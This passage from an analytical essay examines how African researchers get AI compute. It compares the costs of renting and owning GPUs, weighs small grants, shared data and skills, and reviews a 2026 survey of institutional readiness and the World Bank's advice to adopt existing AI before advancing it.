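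Payment is another obstacle. Cloud companies usually want an international bank card, but only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, and very few providers accept the mobile money that many Africans use instead. A university could negotiate a contract and pay by bank transfer, so the card problem mainly affects students and small groups. Exchange rates affect everyone, because prices are in dollars. If a currency loses half its value against the dollar, a research budget in that currency buys half as many hours. Buyers of hardware also pay in dollars, but they pay most of the cost at once and know what they have bought.

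Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders, which can rule out renting a machine abroad. Commercial data centres in Africa could help. Cassava Technologies, working with Nvidia, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in several countries, including South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, for about $720 million. That is far more than all the research machines in the table above, but researchers would benefit only if they could afford the rent.

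### When owning is cheaper than renting

The choice depends largely on how busy the machine would be. An owner pays much the same whether it is working or idle, while someone who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two cost the same when

break-even use = yearly cost of ownership ÷ (8,760 × hourly rental price)

Suppose that owning a GPU costs $11,000 a year and renting one costs $2.50 an hour. Renting it all year would cost $21,900, about twice as much, so owning is cheaper if the GPU is in use more than about half the time.

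Barrett writes that owning is cheaper when demand is almost continuous, which fits this formula. But his comparison covers only hardware costs. It relies on two blog posts, one by Determined AI, a company that sold software for training models, and one by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, rather than on an independent study of research computing in Africa.

Manouan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a team of four that needs a server with eight H100 GPUs. At 2025 prices, the server costs $300,000 to $500,000. Power and cooling add $10,000 to $30,000 a year, support $1,000 to $50,000, and staff $120,000 to $200,000. They put the total at $800,000 to $1 million over three years, or about $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU per year. Renting the same server costs $17 to $98 an hour, or $2.13 to $12.25 per GPU, depending on the provider.

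Staff account for roughly half the cost of ownership, and a single server is an expensive way to employ an engineer. The table therefore also includes a centre where the same staff look after ten servers, using the lowest of the cost estimates throughout:

| Case | Yearly cost per GPU | Rent per GPU-hour | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | $11,000 | $2.50 | 50% |
| One server, cheapest cloud | $33,000–42,000 | $2.13 | 179–224% |
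| One server, dearest cloud | $33,000–42,000 | $12.25 | 31–39% |
| Ten servers, kept for three years, cheapest cloud | $15,400 | $2.13 | 83% |
| Ten servers, kept for five years, cheapest cloud | $10,400 | $2.13 | 56% |

A result above 100% means owning could never be cheaper, however busy the machine was. The conclusion that renting is generally cheaper therefore holds for a small team that can use a cheap provider. If a team can use only the most expensive clouds, perhaps because of payment or data rules, owning costs less even if the server is idle more than half the time.

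Buying computers makes much more sense for a shared centre than for a single team, but only if the centre stays busy and keeps its machines for a long time. Even the illustrative $11,000 assumes about five years of use, with low costs throughout. Rental prices may fall over that period, which would weaken the case for buying. African salaries may be lower than the staff costs assumed here, which would strengthen the case if the centre could find the engineers.

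Power cuts weaken the case for owning a machine. In March 2024, blackouts were making it hard to run South Africa's Lengau supercomputer at full capacity (Mutiso, 2024, *AI in Africa*). If cuts stop a machine for six hours a day, it is available 75% of the time. To reach a break-even point of 50% of all hours, it must then be busy for 67% (50 ÷ 75) of the hours when it has power. For the ten-server centre with a three-year life, the required share rises from 83% to 110%, so owning can no longer be cheaper than the cheapest cloud.

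The actual loss may be greater, because a sudden power cut also destroys any work done since the last save. Batteries and generators reduce the problem but raise the yearly cost. Barrett chose Wits partly because it has land for generating and storing energy. The solar panels planned in Cape Town should produce 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 26 kilowatts. That is enough to run two or three eight-GPU servers at full load, not counting the power for cooling, so the cluster will probably still need the grid.

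A coalition led by the UN Development Programme has identified demand in Africa for 7 million GPU-hours of model training and proposes investments of $150 million. Renting that many hours would cost about $15 million at the lowest price and $86 million at the highest. The investment could pay off over several years if the 7 million hours are one year's demand, but the cost argument for building is much weaker if they cover a longer period.

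Manouan and colleagues recommend renting for immediate needs, building modular centres over the next one to three years, and sharing machines between countries in the long run. That order makes sense because renting shows how much compute researchers use before anyone buys a machine. A government may still reasonably pay extra for a local centre, which can keep sensitive data in the country and train the engineers who run it.

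## Small grants, data and skills, and whether compute is the main shortage

A computing centre is useful only to researchers who have suitable data and know how to train a model on it. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič propose supporting such researchers directly through *micro-projects*, which are grants of a few thousand dollars each with little paperwork.

### Micro-projects in Africa

K4A held two calls for projects, in 2019 and 2020, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Each project had to create a dataset, pursue a new, well-motivated goal, and be accessible to the public and other researchers. The task had to be difficult but manageable, with room to grow. According to Shawe-Taylor and Orlič, the grants were worth $5,000 to $8,000 each. For example, a group in Tanzania worked on recognising tomato pests in images, and one in Malawi worked on extracting information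 from court judgments. The dataset rule was sensible, because other people can use a dataset even if the first model trained on it fails.

K4A also offered prizes of $500 to $3,000 for datasets in African languages. In five months, a group of more than 190 data scientists submitted 35 datasets. Elsewhere the essay gives the number as 30, covering 22 countries and 300 million speakers, and doesn't explain the difference. Nobody counted how many of those speakers benefited.

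In a third activity, held during the first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020, 773 entrants competed to predict the spread of the disease around the world over the following months. The winner's estimates of cumulative deaths per country were off by 208 on average, which would be a small error for a country with 30,000 deaths but a very large one for a country with 50. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič don't compare this error with that of a simple forecast, such as one that extends the previous week's trend. They write that the contest added to the knowledge that helps stem pandemics, but the OECD's overview says that AI in general "contributed little to research and treatment" during the COVID-19 pandemic.

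The model for this was PASCAL2, a European research network that ran from 2008 to 2013. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič argue that very large projects struggle to stay focused, and suggest the much-criticised Human Brain Project as an example. They contrast it with a small PASCAL image-recognition contest whose test images researchers were still using 17 years later. Two chosen examples do not settle the question, since some very large projects, such as the Human Genome Project, succeeded. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič also acknowledge that micro-projects can have scattered effects, and recommend co-ordinating them around a common theme.

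The evidence that the African programme worked is weak. It comes from the network that ran the programme, and there was no comparison group, so some winners might have built the same datasets without a grant. The essay says the successful projects came from nine countries, but its note lists ten projects in six countries.

The claim that overheads were minimal is also hard to check, because the essay doesn't break down K4A's budget of 500,000 Canadian dollars (roughly US$385,000). Ten grants at the top rate would have cost $80,000, and top prizes for all 35 language datasets would have cost another $105,000, so these two items account for at most about half the budget. The rest may have paid for fellowships, workshops and staff, or for projects missing from the list.

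Larger donors did follow. In 2020 IDRC and Sweden's development agency began a four-year, CAD 20 million partnership called Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), the same name as the network K4A had helped to build. Google.org, the Rockefeller Foundation, IDRC and Germany's development agency gave several million US dollars to the Lacuna Fund, which pays for labelled datasets in low- and middle-income countries. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič credit the micro-projects with helping to attract this money. But the AI4D partnership began in the same year as the second call, before most of those projects could have shown results. IDRC had also paid for the micro-projects, so its later support is not an independent judgement of their value.

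Several of the initiatives have lasted. AI4D's website carried a call for papers for the *2nd International Conference on Advancements in Artificial Intelligence within the African Context*, with a March 2026 deadline. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which AI4D supported, is still a flagship project of the Global Center on AI Governance, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The British and Canadian programme that is paying for the University of Cape Town's cluster is also called AI for Development. Its £58 million is about five times the earlier CAD 20 million.

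Masakhane, an online community that works on African-language technology, won a Wikimedia Foundation research award in 2021. K4A then helped it set up a registered foundation in Nairobi. The Masakhane African Languages Hub contributed to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in developing countries. The Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning meeting that Shawe-Taylor and Orlič also mention, plans to publish its 2026 papers in a special volume of a major international AI conference, according to its *Research Papers* page. These communities are better evidence for the bottom-up approach than the forecasting contest, although they also had other supporters.

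The minimum capital that Cirrus was seeking, $105 million, would pay for about 13,000 micro-projects. Separate grants would not give researchers a large shared machine, but they could pay for some computing time. At the lowest cloud price of $2.13 an hour, an $8,000 grant would buy about 3,750 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of the chip-hours that Microsoft used to train its weather model Aurora. But that would leave nothing for collecting data or for the researchers' time.

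### Development aid and shared data

Addo argues for development aid, which can do what a small grant cannot. Aid agencies can help governments write data-protection laws, build data systems for several countries and pay for centres of excellence. They can also support researcher exchanges, which would benefit from easier visa rules.

The best example in the essay is the Africa Regional Data Cube, which supports work in Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Before researchers can compare satellite images of the same place, somebody has to correct them for the effects of the atmosphere and line them up exactly. With a *data cube*, engineers do this once for everybody and store the results by location and date. A researcher can then look up how a patch of forest changed over ten years without processing the images first.

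A shared dataset like this also saves compute and skilled work, because groups don't each have to repeat the same preparation. Addo writes that the cube has helped with problems such as food security and deforestation, but gives no example of a decision or a scientific result that depended on it.

Some useful data already exist but belong to companies. After a cyclone hit Bangladesh in 2013, the telephone company Grameenphone shared anonymous call records with researchers, who used them to study how people moved before and after the storm. Addo suggests that poor countries first list important research questions, which would give companies a specific reason to share data.

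Addo's example of a centre of excellence, the African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, is near Brazzaville, the capital of the Republic of Congo, and not in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, as the essay says. The government and the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) inaugurated it on 24 February 2022, according to UNECA's *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville*. UNECA's press release the next day was headlined *Congo government applauds ECA as AI research centre goes operational in Brazzaville* (2022).

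The centre was far from finished. The law creating it dates from May 2024, and the government approved its statutes in July 2025 (Journal officiel de la République du Congo, 2025). Visitors from a Russian university toured the construction site in December 2024 (HSE University, *Center's Delegation visited the Republic of the Congo*). In September 2025, the Congolese digital minister announced the creation of the centre again, this time with a Chinese partner (TechAfrica News, *Congo Showcases Digital Infrastructure Gains and AI Ambitions in Xiamen*, 2025).

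By April 2026 Russia had committed to financing the third and fourth phases by converting debt into development spending, but the money had not yet arrived, according to TechAfrica News' *Congo and Russia Strengthen Digital and AI Cooperation During High-Level Meeting* (2026). The centre may be doing some research, but four years after it opened the announcements were still about partners, plans and money. The centre is called African, but its statutes give eight of the nine voting seats on the board to the Congolese state and one to UNECA, so no other African government or university has a vote.

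### Automating the experts' work

In another essay in the OECD's book, the computer scientist Joaquin Vanschoren proposes automating model design where experts are scarce. Normally a specialist chooses a type of model and its settings, trains it, looks at the errors and tries again. With *automated machine learning*, software tries many designs, tests each on data not used in training, and keeps the best.

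This automation replaces skilled work with compute. Trying 100 designs can take up to 100 times as much compute as training one, although good software reduces this by abandoning bad designs early. Automation therefore suits a group with a small dataset and a model that needs little compute, and is much less useful to one that barely has enough for a single training run. People still have to maintain the cluster, collect data and notice when a model scores well for a bad reason, such as learning to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than the disease.

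The World Bank reports that AI coding assistants now let people with little or no programming experience build applications by describing them in everyday language. As a result, the shortage of people who can write code is becoming less serious, and the shortage of people who can judge the results is becoming relatively more important.

### A survey of African research institutions

Barrett gives priority to computers, with engineers to accompany them, while Shawe-Taylor and Orlič put small grants and datasets first. To find out which shortage holds research back most, one could start by checking how busy the existing computers are. If researchers wait days to use them, more hardware would help immediately, but if the computers are idle, something else is missing.

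The best recent evidence is a survey from March and April 2026 by Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. The Science for Africa Foundation, a research organisation in Nairobi, published it. Institutions in 28 countries sent 118 responses, and the researchers kept the 67 that were complete and consistent enough. Those 67 may come from fewer than 28 countries, although the foundation's press release, *New White Paper* (2026), refers to 67 institutions in 28 countries.

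Each institution rated itself from 0 to 3 on questions in eight areas. With the weights that Korir and colleagues chose, the overall score is

R = (2C + 2G + 1.5S + D + N + E + 0.75P + 0.75F) ÷ 10

C stands for ordinary processors, G for GPUs, S for software, D for data storage and management, N for internet connections, E for energy, P for governance and procurement, and F for funding. The average was 1.20 out of 3, which the researchers express as a "readiness" of 40.1%.

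This figure doesn't show which shortage matters most, because institutions that need opposite kinds of help can get the same score. An institution with top marks for both kinds of hardware and zero for everything else would score (6 + 6) ÷ 10 = 1.2. So would one with no hardware and 2 out of 3 for everything else, although a separate rule would keep it in a low category. The figure also doesn't mean that African institutions have 40% of what European ones have, because the survey covered only institutions in Africa. A site with eight suitable GPUs already gets 2 out of 3 for quantity.

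The scores for individual areas are more informative. GPUs, ordinary processors, software and internet connections were among the weakest. Korir and colleagues rightly emphasise that hardware is not the only constraint, but their results also support the view that it is a serious one. The survey did not score skills separately, so it doesn't show whether they are a bigger constraint than hardware.

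One question did cover how busy the machines were, but Korir and colleagues averaged the answers with those to four other questions about ordinary processors, and they counted long queues as a sign of maturity. A cluster where people wait more than three days therefore gets 3 points, and one that hardly anybody uses gets none.

The sample is not representative either. The foundation recruited institutions through its mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so those already interested in computing were more likely to answer. Most of the institutions worked on health or climate. Nobody checked the answers, and the researchers used Google Translate for the French, Portuguese and Arabic versions.

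The scores for countries, which range from 34.6% to 49.9%, are even less certain. To avoid extreme results from small samples, the researchers added five imaginary average responses to each country's real ones. A country with one real response of 100% would score (100 + 5 × 40.1) ÷ 6 = 50.1%. This method narrows the range, so the real differences between countries may be much larger.

Korir and colleagues are more convincing on how the shortages interact. Some institutions have GPUs but nobody experienced in running them. Universities need system administrators, research programmers and data managers, but industry often pays them more. Many institutions also have a nominally fast internet connection that old campus networks or strict firewalls slow down. Tenders and import rules can delay hardware, and the grant may expire before the university can buy it.

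They recommend that before a site receives a machine, it should show who will run it, who will help users and how it will pay the continuing costs. Regional teams could help sites that lack specialists, and funders would judge success by the number of active users instead of the number of GPUs. Nine people from the surveyed institutions discussed these ideas online in May and broadly agreed, but they were a small, self-selected group and had already read a draft of the paper.

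### Adopting AI before advancing it

The World Bank recommends that developing countries adopt existing AI first, then adapt it to local needs, and only later try to advance the technology themselves. The steps need different things:

| Step | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | A clinic uses an existing diagnostic tool | Electricity, internet, basic education |
| Adapt | Developers adjust an open model to a local language | Some compute, local data, people with AI skills |
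| Advance | A company trains one of the world's best models | Huge data centres, leading researchers, billions of dollars |

The argument is mainly about cost. The biggest US companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the yearly output of many developing countries. Even the first step is difficult in some places, since 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024. The World Bank expects most of the benefit to come from the second step.

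One objection is that this would leave poor countries as consumers of technology that foreign companies control. Korir and colleagues argue that African countries cannot depend on foreign platforms indefinitely, especially for sensitive data. The World Bank also acknowledges the danger of dependence, but sees adaptation as a way out. Malaysia, for example, assembled and manufactured computer chips for decades before a Malaysian company launched a locally designed advanced chip in 2025. Malaysia's success doesn't show that other countries would manage the same, and even if they did, it could take decades.

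In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Korir and colleagues also expect Africa's best near-term opportunities to come from adapting and testing models more than from training the largest ones, and they want regional computing centres for this work. The World Bank also wants affordable compute for local developers, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how much to build and how soon.

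The objection is also weaker for science than for the AI industry. A biologist in Kampala who uses a foreign company's model to predict a protein's shape is a consumer of AI, but may still be the first to discover how a local parasite resists a drug. This dependence becomes a problem if the company raises its prices, withdraws the model or never makes one for the parasites that matter in Uganda.

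### What cheaper AI changes

The World Bank reports that the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably. If the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 now, such as extracting results from thousands of scientific papers, would cost $100 in a year and $10 in two. Even if the researcher's currency lost half its value against the dollar, the price in local money would fall by 80% in the first year. This example assumes a fixed level of performance, so researchers who always need the newest model would save less.

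Researchers can also choose from many open-weight models. The World Bank's examples include DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all from China. Once researchers have downloaded a model, its maker cannot take it away, and they can use it on patient records without sending the records abroad. However, the supply may not last. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

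Large open-weight models also need a lot of GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to load the model, one more than Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer has. Smaller models run on a single GPU or even a laptop, and they may be good enough for many scientific tasks.

These changes help much less with training a new model on local data. More efficient models can lower the price of a given level of performance while the rent for a GPU stays the same. A group that wants to train its own weather model still needs dozens of GPUs for weeks. A middle option is *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train an existing model a little further on their own data. This usually takes far less compute than training from scratch, so an open-weight model can save a poor research group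 most of the cost of training.

Researchers who use or fine-tune existing models are therefore likely to run short of data and skilled people before they run short of GPUs. Compute is still a serious obstacle for those who train large scientific models from scratch, and they also need data and skilled people.

Even people who only use a model need local data to check it. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical habits from rich countries. An eye-screening tool elsewhere rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training images. A cheaper or more powerful model could make the same mistakes. Somebody has to compare the results with local patients' records to find them, which takes a doctor's time but very little compute.
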